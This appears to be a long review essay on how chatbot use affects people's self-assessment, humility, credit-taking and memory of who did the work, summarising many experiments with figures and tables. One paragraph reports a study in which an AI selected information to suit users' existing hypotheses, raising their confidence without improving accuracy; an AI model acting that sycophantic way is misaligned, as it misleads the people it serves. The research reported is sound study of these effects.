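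A survey comparing frequent chatbot users with other people could be misleading. If unsure people are more likely to turn to a chatbot, frequent users might look modest even if using it had made each of them more confident.

### What better models would change

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models make far fewer mistakes on logic problems. Dolan notes that the pattern could change as models become more accurate. The overestimates might shrink or disappear even if people got no better at judging themselves.

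Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer on a share *r* of the problems, chosen at random, and relies on her own answer for the rest. If M is the score the AI would get alone and U is her unaided score, her assisted score A will be, on average:

A = rM + (1 − r)U

The following scores are invented. Both people accept half of the older model's answers. The newer model is more reliable, so they accept 90 percent of its answers.

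| | Weak reasoner | Strong reasoner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| With an older model that scores 14 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| With a newer model that scores 19 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 0.8 |

If both people believe they scored 17, the weak reasoner is wrong by seven points with the older model and by less than one point with the newer one. Her error shrinks because the AI is now as good as she had always assumed, although she knows no more about her own logic than before.

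An assisted score also becomes a weaker measure of the person's own ability. With the newer model, an eight-point difference in ability produces a difference of less than one point in assisted scores, and it would produce none if both people accepted every answer. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, scores already varied less with AI (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than without it (3.6 points).

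Homework marks in the Chinese study were already a poor measure of what students knew. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* connects this with AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's proposal that schools base most grades on work done in class.

More accurate AI could also make a false sense of mastery harder to discover. A student using a poor chatbot sometimes gets a bad mark for an essay she thought was good, and may then question how much she understood. If she always gets the mark she expects with a better chatbot, she will be right about her essays but have no reason from her marks to wonder how she would do alone.

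## Whether AI makes people less willing to say "I don't know"

Critics think AI also makes people less willing to admit ignorance, because a person with a chatbot open can answer almost anything. The most direct test is to give people questions they probably can't answer and count how often they decline to answer.

### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People typed their answers and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers counted either response as suspending judgement.

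In Study 1a, with 314 people, a randomly chosen group could ask the AI model Step 3.5 Flash about each question before answering. They declined to answer 6 percent of the questions, while people without AI declined 36 percent. The model had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people in Study 1b, showing prerecorded answers from the model to anyone in the AI group who asked for advice. The gap widened, with people declining 3 percent of questions when they had AI and 44 percent when they didn't.

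In Study 2, 812 people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. People with AI averaged 76 but got only 10 percent of the questions right, while people without AI averaged 30 and got 28 percent right. The average for people without AI is a little lower because it includes their ratings for questions they declined to answer. But they declined only 17 percent, so even if they rated all of those zero, they averaged about 36 on the rest.

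Press coverage made the results look more uniform than they were. In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Constantin (2026) puts the fall in the share of questions people declined to answer, from 44 to 3 percent, beside the rise in confidence, but those figures come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, the share fell from 17 to 1 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged people without AI to guess.

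People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. So the AI must have led some of them to abandon answers they already knew or could have worked out.

In Study 4, which had 853 participants, the advice appeared beside every question whether or not people wanted it. When nothing was at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent among those who didn't see it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI, which matters now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

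### What payment for accuracy changed

The first two experiments had no penalty for wrong answers, so participants had little reason not to guess. In the last three, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would earn 10 cents for each correct answer, lose 10 cents for each wrong one and get nothing for declining to answer. The researchers included a reminder of this rule with every question in Study 3, which had 843 participants, and in Study 4.

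| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. In Studies 2 and 3, where they could choose whether to consult the AI, it also made them do so less often. In Study 3, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. When paid, they declined to answer slightly more often in Studies 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without AI.

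Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline questions more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The results of Study 3 didn't support the second prediction. Payment raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Proportionally, payment had a much larger effect on people with AI, who went from declining 2 percent of questions to declining 8 percent.

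The payment rule also provides a standard for judging when people should have declined. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

Answering therefore earns money on average only when a person is more than 50 percent likely to be right. In Study 2, paid participants with AI lost about 38 cents each over the six questions by this rule, while participants without AI lost about 7 cents.

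Yet the people with AI may have been following the rule. Their average confidence was 74, and someone who really has a 74 percent chance of being right should answer. People without AI answered 79 percent of the questions even though their average confidence was 38, so they weren't especially cautious.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people demand less certainty of themselves once a fluent answer is available. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that people demanded as much certainty as before but thought their answers were much more likely to be right. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing how often people with and without AI decline to answer when they are equally confident in their best answer.

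### Why the AI was usually wrong

If the AI had been reliable, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have been following good advice, which is not a failure of judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model that nearly always got them wrong.

At least two of the 18 model answers that the researchers recorded (three per question) fit their list of acceptable responses. One was that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, and the other was that the *Bend It Like Beckham* uniform is white, though the model added dark blue trim. Someone who copied every answer would have got about one in ten right, which is close to the 7 to 11 percent that people with AI got right without payment.

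The design makes the harm easy to see but limits what we can conclude about ordinary use. Under the payment rule, someone who copies every answer from an AI that is right 90 percent of the time earns an average of 8 cents per question, while someone who declines to answer earns nothing. If the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, copying loses an average of 8 cents per question. Participants got no feedback on which kind of AI they were using, and most had probably had better advice from chatbots before.

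Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right. They also asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the film questions. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. With models like these, people might say "I don't know" just as rarely but be right much more often.

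The experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a friend or a website. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that a chatbot is riskier than a search engine because it gives a single decisive answer, while a search might turn up sources that disagree. That is plausible, but without a comparison group, the effect might come from having any ready-made answer.

### Following a chatbot's mistakes

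*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and an AI that was right about half the time. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles, and 238 of them could consult GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

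People without AI solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71 percent when it was set to give right answers and 32 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The average of 71 and 32 is about 51 percent, so people did slightly better with this unreliable chatbot than without it. Their confidence rose more than their scores did. People without AI reported an average confidence of 65 percent, about 20 points above their score, while people with access reported 77 percent, about 26 points above theirs. That six-point increase in overconfidence is a much smaller effect than the film experiments found.

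Across all the experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73 percent of the time, but this rate probably exaggerates how often they surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people even without a chatbot. Someone who had already decided the ball costs 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, would count as having surrendered. The fall from 46 to 32 percent correct is better evidence of harm, because it compares people who had access to bad advice with people who had none.

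In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse overall, but the large gap between their results with good and bad advice remained.

The third experiment, with 450 people, combined payment with immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. With both, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 percent with neither. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, since it let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes, but the experiment didn't separate the two. People were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

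Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better system can be the best thing to do. Their experiments help explain why people with AI might stop saying "I don't know". But they didn't measure how often people declined to answer, so the experiments don't show how often that happens when the AI is sometimes right.

### Trusting the AI or trusting oneself

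After each film question in Study 2, people answered "How confident are you about your answer?" Someone asked which animal was on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix* might have copied "boar" from the AI. She could then rate her confidence at 80 only because she trusted the AI, while knowing that she had no memory of the ship.

Repeating an AI's answer instead of saying "I don't know" need not be a failure of humility, meaning owning one's limitations. Whitcomb and colleagues expect humble people to seek help and to say "I don't know" more often, but these two signs of humility conflict in the film experiments. A person who doesn't know the answer and asks the AI is seeking help, but if she then types what it told her, the researchers record that she failed to suspend judgement.

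The people who abandoned an answer they knew for the AI's wrong one seem too deferential rather than arrogant. They gave their own knowledge too little weight, which is closer to the servility that Whitcomb and colleagues contrast with humility. That is also a fault, but not the false sense of mastery that critics describe.

The scoring also left little room for people to answer while admitting ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues counted any real attempt as an answer, including hedged guesses such as "green?". Under that rule, "The AI says boar, but I have no idea" would presumably count as an answer too, although an honest person might say exactly that. If the history student's tutor asks why a king needed parliament's consent for a tax, the student can read out her chatbot's explanation and say where it came from, or present it as something she knew. The scoring in the film experiments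 doesn't distinguish between these two responses.

Researchers can measure people's trust in themselves and their trust in AI separately. Colombatto and colleagues had people rate their confidence in planning an event and, separately, their confidence in the AI's information. In the experiment where people could choose whether to see advice, those who asked for it became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. The two groups may have differed from the start, but the result shows why a single confidence rating isn't enough. Even "How confident were you in planning this event?" is ambiguous for someone who planned it with the AI's help.

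A better question would be "Could you have answered this alone?" Researchers should ask it before the advice appears, because an answer can seem obvious once a person has seen it. They could then take the AI away, give everyone new questions and count how often people decline. The two explanations predict different results:

| | She trusts the AI | She overrates herself |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer she got from the AI | High | High |
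| "Could you have answered this alone?" | No | Yes |
| New questions without AI | Declines as often as people who never had AI | Declines less often than they do |
| Learning that the AI is often wrong | Becomes much less confident | Changes little |

The film experiments tested only the first row, where the predictions are the same. Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many logic problems they could solve alone, and the answers didn't change after a session with ChatGPT, which fits the trust-in-AI explanation better. The third row matters most for the critics' argument. If the history student says "I don't know" as readily as ever once her laptop is closed, she still knows the limits of her own knowledge.

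### Measured humility

Psychologists usually measure intellectual humility with questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." Counting how often people say "I don't know" may not measure humility, because the same behaviour can have many causes. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* gives the example of seeking information, which might reflect humility, curiosity or anxiety. Likewise, someone might leave a question about films blank out of humility or boredom.

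That experiment comes closest to testing whether talking to an AI changes people's humility. Its 400 participants filled in a humility questionnaire before and after a conversation of about 12 minutes with GPT-4.1. Half of them had conversations unrelated to humility, in which they talked about American health care or firefighters, or argued about whether cats are better than dogs. This group's humility scores rose by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, so there was no sign that talking to an AI had made them less humble.

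The other half discussed humility itself with the chatbot, which asked them to explain the idea, apply it to situations and give their own examples. Their scores rose by 0.26 points, and two weeks later their advantage over the first group was as large as before. They may have gained some of those points because they had just learned which answers a humble person would give. The first group's result is weak evidence about the history student, because nobody in that group was asking a chatbot to do their work.

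In *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), 194 people researched a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a chatbot or a search engine, assigned at random. Everyone then completed a humility questionnaire, but the researchers treated humility as a fixed trait that might affect learning and didn't report whether the two groups' scores differed.

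Chatbot users felt about as certain of their opinions afterwards as search engine users did, averaging 4.37 out of 5 compared with 4.36. Two-thirds of each group hadn't changed their opinion, which suggests that many had made up their minds about topics such as school uniforms long before the study.

A chatbot that agrees with its user may be a greater danger. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when an AI chose information to suit people's existing hypotheses, they became more confident in those hypotheses but got no closer to the truth. This is closer to what critics fear than the film experiments are, because people became surer of their own ideas. A student who tells a chatbot her theory about medieval taxation and gets only supporting examples may see less reason to say she isn't sure.

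Humility may also affect how people use AI. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one AI-written conversation about exercise and mental health. Among students who read pseudoscientific advice, such as a claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", those with higher humility scores found it less credible. Humility made no detectable difference to how students rated accurate advice. With only 33 students in each group, the results tentatively suggest that people who are aware of their limits don't simply believe whatever an AI tells them.

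Humbler people may also be more willing to use AI. *Intellectual humility and acceptance of AI* (2023), a blog post about research by Li, reports that among 243 Chinese university students, those who scored higher on humility were more accepting of ChatGPT and less afraid of it. If such students also use it more, comparing frequent users with other people on humility would be as misleading as comparing them on confidence.

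Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues, in *Can reasoning make you humble?*, found that people's humility scores rose slightly after they answered knowledge tests. This gives some support to the argument critics can draw from Kahane, that a student who never struggles has little to remind her of her limits.

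## Whether people count the AI's work as their own

A history student who puts her name on a chatbot's essay may or may not think she wrote it. She might believe that the essay shows her own talent. She might know that it doesn't and keep quiet because she fears a lower mark. Or she might have known at first which ideas came from the chatbot and forgotten months later.

People's private beliefs about who did the work, their public claims and their faulty memories each need different evidence, though critics tend to treat them as one. A student who hides her chatbot use knows she had help, so her silence is dishonest but isn't evidence of a false sense of mastery. Forgetting the help is more likely to mislead her about her own ability, because she may come to believe she never had it.

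### The LLM fallacy and its opposite

*The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) gives the fullest account of how users might take credit for an AI's work. People commit the fallacy when they mistake work done with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, for evidence of their independent competence. This can happen even when the AI makes no mistakes, so a student could commit the fallacy with a flawless essay.

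Kim and colleagues blame three features of chatbots: users can't see how the text was produced, the text is fluent, and it arrives almost at once. Suppose the history student types a vague request about medieval taxation, gets a polished paragraph, asks for a change and repeats this five times. She can no longer tell which points were hers. Fluent prose usually comes from a skilled writer, so she takes it as a sign of her own skill. She has also done little of the reasoning and had few chances to notice what she doesn't understand. The same error could affect people who produce working programs they can't explain or send fluent messages in languages they don't speak.

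Kim and colleagues' paper presents a framework and contains no original data. Its section on real-world patterns relies on earlier studies, which mostly measure how AI affects performance and reliance. They call for experiments that compare how competent people feel with and without AI, vary how visible the AI's contribution is, and follow users over time. The little existing evidence is mixed. GPT Tutor inflated Turkish students' opinion of how they had done unaided, but solving logic problems with ChatGPT did not change people's opinion of their unaided ability.

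Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, predict the opposite of the LLM fallacy. They interviewed 12 university students about the messages the students send, and have so far analysed six of the interviews closely. The students described 80 kinds of contact with university staff, such as emailing an instructor, and used AI for 62 of them. They used it for only six of 30 kinds of contact with other students. One reason they used AI was that they doubted their own writing.

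Ren and Cho then modelled what happens when a student emails an instructor. If she writes the email herself and gets a friendly reply, she becomes a little more confident in her own writing. If she has an AI write a request for an extension and changes a sentence before sending it, a friendly reply makes her more confident in the AI's writing instead.

This is also a hypothesis, since nobody measured the students' confidence before and after a reply. Ren and Cho draw on research showing that success raises people's self-confidence less when they attribute it to something else. The reasoning assumes that users attribute their success to the AI, which critics of AI doubt.

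Both predictions could be right about different users. Ren and Cho modelled a student who hands over nearly everything and would almost certainly notice that the AI wrote the email. The LLM fallacy requires a longer exchange in which it becomes hard to tell who contributed what. A student who pastes in her essay question and submits the answer may therefore be less likely to fool herself about who wrote it than a classmate who trades paragraphs with a chatbot for two days, even though the classmate has a much better claim to having written her essay.

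### How much of the work feels like theirs

People generally feel less ownership of work when AI has done more of it, as the chatbot users did in Kosmyna and colleagues' essay experiment. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, had 379 Americans write a short essay or story. Some wrote alone, some had ChatGPT polish their sentences, and some started from a draft by ChatGPT. Those who started from its draft felt less ownership than those who wrote alone. The essay writers among them also took less pride in their work and were less willing to accept responsibility if someone criticised it for misinformation, bias or invading privacy. Participants could turn down the AI help they were offered, so the groups may have differed from the start, although the researchers adjusted for background and prior confidence.

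Writing essays with ChatGPT also made people more confident about future writing. Li and colleagues asked how confident people would be if they wrote in the same way again, which for ChatGPT users meant writing with ChatGPT. Their answers therefore measure confidence in assisted performance, and fit Ren and Cho's prediction at least as well as they fit the LLM fallacy.

How much credit people take also depends on when they use the AI. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used an LLM from the start of a brainstorming task rated their own credit at 3.4 on average, compared with 4.3 for people who came up with ideas alone before using it. They also gave the LLM more credit, 5.4 compared with 4.2. Both differences are in the direction one would expect from how the groups used the LLM.

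Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans and 250 Britons to recall a creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In both countries, people rated the AI-assisted work as less creative, at about 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5.4. They also felt it reflected less of who they were. However, people chose which works to recall, so they may have compared, for example, a treasured painting with a birthday invitation generated in a minute.

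These results count against the idea that people credit themselves with everything the AI produces, but they don't show that people take the right amount of credit. Suppose a chatbot supplied 80 percent of what is good in an essay and the student feels that half of it is hers. She feels much less ownership than if she had written the essay alone, but she is still claiming two and a half times her share. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how much credit people feel they deserve with a record of what they and the AI each contributed.

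Feeling that work is one's own is also different from believing one could have done it alone. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (August 2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe one AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 42 percent said they could definitely have done the first task without AI, compared with 63 percent for the second. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and they used AI to make the pictures they had imagined. The tasks that didn't feel like people's own were often routine emails and formatting that they could have done but didn't want to.

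The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from well-educated heavy users in the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not hold for people in general. But the picture-book makers show that people can feel strong ownership without a false sense of mastery, since they knew they couldn't draw.

### Putting one's name to it

People often sign AI text that they don't feel they own. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) describes a first study run in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Thirty people each made four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one alone and made the other three with GPT-3, by editing its draft, choosing from three texts or accepting the only text on offer. They then uploaded the postcards to a website with a blank author field.

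When the researchers asked who should own each text, participants leaned towards the AI for all three kinds of AI text. Yet only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, depending on how they had made the postcard. Draxler and colleagues call this gap between ownership and declared authorship the AI ghostwriter effect. It is close to the opposite of the LLM fallacy, because these people publicly claimed authorship of text they did not think was theirs.

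The gap shrank when the website made it easier to mention the AI. In a second study, 96 participants accepted the AI's text without editing it, then picked authors from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of these, 71 named the AI, compared with only seven of 30 for unedited text in the first study. Many people who leave the AI out may therefore be following the form rather than trying to deceive. A name on a postcard also tells the reader who sent it, so adding one is not necessarily a claim to have written the text, just as signing a printed birthday card is not a claim to have composed the verse.

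One result in the second study supports the critics. Each participant also posted a text supposedly by a human ghostwriter, though GPT-3 had written that one too. People felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it, which suggests that they more readily count a machine's help as their own than a person's. Participants also named the human ghostwriter slightly more often than the AI (79 times compared with 71), but the test statistic that Draxler and colleagues report is too large for those counts, so the difference may be due to chance.

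Users also have a reason besides vanity to keep quiet about using AI, since other people may punish them for it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 people in the United Kingdom 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of strangers who had earned £1 by counting emojis in pictures. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of a bonus, and they gained nothing by it. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of anyone who had relied on an AI for all five pictures, and the more a stranger had used AI, the more they destroyed.

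Denying AI use did not protect people, even those who had used none. Strangers who said they had used no AI lost more than strangers whose records showed they had used none, presumably because participants suspected them of lying. At high levels of use, strangers who reported their own use lost less than those whose records showed it, so a heavy user might gain a little by admitting it.

People may judge a letter or an essay differently from emoji counting, which is a dull task with a cash prize. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), 139 people who knew that a man had used AI for parts of a message suggested why he had done so. Nine of their reasons concerned bad character or a lack of warmth, while 52 concerned his situation, such as a shortage of time or a sensitive subject.

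People who are proud of work they did with AI may still hide its role for fear of losing credit. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents worried that if they mentioned AI, others would assume they had done nothing themselves. One said of the work, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Others were happy to explain how they had used AI but didn't want a simple label on the result. Ren and Cho's students checked that their emails didn't look AI-written before sending them, which they could do only because they remembered where the text had come from.

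### What people remember a week later

The strongest evidence that people mistake an AI's contribution for their own comes from a memory experiment. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three words, and later wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When they used it for ideas, they had to paste in its words and could edit them only by deleting, so there was little doubt that the ideas were the chatbot's.

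About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
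| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own 62 percent of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

People also credited their own ideas to AI, and did so 36 percent of the time when the chatbot had written the sentence for the idea. It seems that people who couldn't remember where an idea came from judged by who had written the sentence. Averaged over the four conditions, participants claimed about 40 percent of the AI's ideas as their own and credited about 20 percent of their own ideas to AI. They mistook who had written a sentence about equally often in both directions, roughly 15 percent of the time.

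Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guesswork, and estimated that people remembered the source of 39 percent of the ideas they recognised and 62 percent of the sentences. When people had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. The history student might therefore forget that her best argument came from a chatbot, but remember, or even exaggerate, how much of the prose it wrote.

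The pattern fits the suggestion that people are more likely to misremember who did what when they mix their own work with an AI's than when they delegate all of it. People who had used AI for both the idea and the writing correctly remembered the idea's source twice as often as people who had written up an AI's idea themselves. A student who hands in whatever the chatbot produces may be less likely to forget where it came from than one who writes her own essay from its outline, although writing the essay gives her far more practice.

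The test was harder than remembering where an essay came from. Participants had entered 40 tiny ideas in one sitting, and a week later they saw only the sentences. Someone who had composed a sentence had an obvious reason to think the idea behind it was hers too. A student who has spent days on one argument about parliament and taxation should remember its origin better, and she could check her chat history. But the test came after only a week, and a student has much longer to forget over an academic year.

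The experiment also had no group that worked with another person. Psychologists have long known that people unknowingly claim one another's ideas after brainstorming together, so AI may not be unusual. The researchers asked participants where ideas came from, but not what they thought of their own ability. Someone who wrongly remembers suggesting a ban on plastic bags won't necessarily conclude that she is creative. Making the same mistake about the best idea in every essay for a year might more plausibly raise her opinion of herself, but nobody has tested that.

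### Whether users think they deserve their success

The last step of the critics' argument is that AI users come to regard their success as self-made and deserved. Researchers have measured ownership, pride, credit and guilt, and have asked observers what AI users deserve, but they do not seem to have asked the users themselves whether they deserve their success.

Observers' judgments don't show whether users count the AI's work as their own. The people who destroyed emoji counters' bonuses apparently thought that heavy AI users hadn't earned their money. Niszczota and Grützner also cite research by Lim and Schmälzle in which people regarded results achieved with AI as less deserved. But the emoji counters themselves may have felt fully entitled to their pound, since they had used a tool that the rules allowed.

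The closest evidence of a user's own view comes from a respondent in Wei and colleagues' survey, who would tell people that AI had generated almost all of a piece of work because otherwise "I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve". One careful respondent in a small survey proves little, but the remark shows that a user can be aware of how much AI contributed, an awareness that critics expect AI users to lose.

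Some users feel guilty about work they made with AI. In Carson and colleagues' American study, average guilt was 2.2 out of 7 for AI-assisted works and 1.5 for works people had made alone, while shame was about 2.0 and 1.6. The British results were similar. These differences are small, and 1 on the scales means hardly any guilt or shame, so most people felt little of either. According to *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025), writing with AI feels like cheating to many people because they think writing requires their own thought. Carson and colleagues also describe a study by Hass and colleagues in which people felt guiltier about having AI write an emotionally meaningful message than about writing it themselves. Passing off the AI's words as their own seemed dishonest to them, so they must have known that they hadn't written the message.

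Other users may have the opposite of a false sense of mastery. People with the *impostor phenomenon* doubt their ability despite evidence of success, and fear that others will find them out. *When Does It Become Cheating?* (2026) reports that computing students with stronger impostor feelings were more likely to judge a scenario involving AI to be serious cheating. This correlation comes from one of only three survey questions about AI, and it doesn't show that using AI causes such feelings. It suggests, though, that the same help could make some students complacent while convincing others that they are frauds.

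But guilt isn't the humility Sandel has in mind. A student might feel guilty because she broke a rule, and stop feeling guilty when her university changes the rule. She might feel uneasy about one essay and still believe she deserves her place on the honours list.

A test would have to measure separately whether people think they deserved their success and whether they think they achieved it on their own. Researchers could randomly assign people to do a demanding task alone, with a chatbot or with a human tutor, and make sure that members of all three groups succeeded. Participants would then rate how much ability, effort, luck, other people and the AI contributed to the result. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) already has separate scales for how much credit writers give themselves and the AI for ideas, structure and wording. Participants could also decide how much of a cash prize to share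 with someone who had failed. If the critics are right, people who succeeded with the chatbot should keep more of the prize than those who succeeded with the tutor.

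## Ways of using AI that keep self-judgement accurate

A third position holds that the harm depends on how people use AI, whereas critics and defenders often argue as if it affected all users in the same way. In its strongest form, this position says that people can keep using AI and still know their limits if they regularly see evidence of what they can do alone. On this view, the history student could work with a chatbot all year without developing a false sense of mastery, provided that every few weeks she wrote an essay by herself and saw what mark it got.

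A good habit of AI use could narrow the gap between a writer's believed and actual ability by improving her writing or by correcting her opinion of her ability. These effects need separate tests, and many trials have tested only whether people learned more.

### Trying first and limiting help

Attempting a task before asking AI for help might help students judge their own ability more accurately. A student who plans her essay before opening the chatbot gets some practice and has her own plan to compare with the chatbot's. The Microsoft review cites Kumar and colleagues, who found that people learned more mathematics if they tried the problems before a language model helped them. Fischer and colleagues found the reverse with textbook reading, where students who could use an AI tutor throughout outscored those who had to read alone first. Both findings are about learning, not the accuracy of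 self-judgement.

*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) also measured self-assessment. In the study, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and answered questions on each. One group could always use a chatbot, another never could, and a third could use it only when a program unlocked it. The researchers had trained the program on simulated students to favour unlocking the chatbot for those who had already struggled with a question. After an unrelated drawing task, everyone took a test without AI and said which of their answers they thought were right.

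| Average out of 8 | Always had AI | Timed access | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers they thought were right | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Answers that were right | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Overestimate | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The students with timed access scored higher than those who always had the chatbot, and they correctly judged whether they had got a question right more often (6.0 compared with 5.2 questions). But the number of correct judgements rises automatically with the score, because a student who thinks all her answers are right makes a correct judgement every time she gets one right. How far students overestimated their scores is more informative, and the groups differed on this by less than half a question, which could easily be chance.

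The students who always had the chatbot learned less, but they also thought they had got fewer answers right, so they overestimated themselves no more than students who never had it. This counts against the claim that AI produces a false sense of mastery, at least for a session of about an hour.

Students with timed access also made very little use of the chatbot. 43 percent never used it, and the group did no better on the test than students who had no chatbot. Rotter and colleagues put everyone in a workshop session into the same group, and with only nine sessions, differences between them could have affected the results.

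Raising the cost of AI help is a cruder way to limit its use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help less often when it cost more. Their performance with AI also overstated how well they later did alone.

### Predicting a score and checking it

The most direct remedy is for a student to write down the mark she expects on a test taken without AI, take the test, and compare her prediction with the result. She then has her own values for B and U.

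Lee and colleagues tested a tool that asked people studying a topic to compare, every 15 minutes, their own estimate of what they had learned with a score predicted by an AI, according to the Microsoft review. Average learning gains were 16.3 percent with the tool and 7.4 percent in the control group. Among students who started out overconfident, calibration improved by 4.1 percent. The tool seems to have done more for learning than for calibration. Students may also find it easier to dismiss a predicted score than a bad mark.

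In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), 87 people assessed themselves before and after a tutorial designed to correct their self-assessment. Their average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 on the researchers' scale, and both overestimators and underestimators improved. Some of that improvement may be chance, because people who misjudge themselves badly once tend to come closer the next time even without a tutorial, and this analysis had no comparison group that went without one.

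General advice to monitor one's own thinking may not be enough. *An Integrated Machine Learning and Hierarchical Variance Decomposition Pipeline* (2026) cites earlier research in which classroom training in such monitoring did not always make students' self-assessments more accurate, but chances to evaluate their own work did.

### Feedback on how one uses AI

People might also hand less work to AI if they could see how much they were handing over. Maier and colleagues tested this in their experiment with fractions. After each practice problem, some participants read a short note, generated by a language model, about how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice. The note also gave them something to notice about their own understanding as they worked on the next problems, but it didn't tell them to use the chatbot less.

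Participants who received these notes asked for complete answers on about 12 percent of the practice problems, compared with about 16 percent among other chatbot users. On the unaided test, they got about 66 percent of the questions right, compared with 60 percent for the other chatbot users. Both differences were statistically significant only in the one-sided tests the researchers had planned. The notes only brought people back to the level of the control group, who practised without a chatbot and got 65 percent right.

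Maier and colleagues also had participants predict their test scores and rate their confidence in each answer, though these self-estimates were not among the main outcomes. The notes did not significantly affect the accuracy of either. They seem to have changed what people did without making them better judges of themselves, perhaps because people learned from them how much help they had taken but not how they would do without it.

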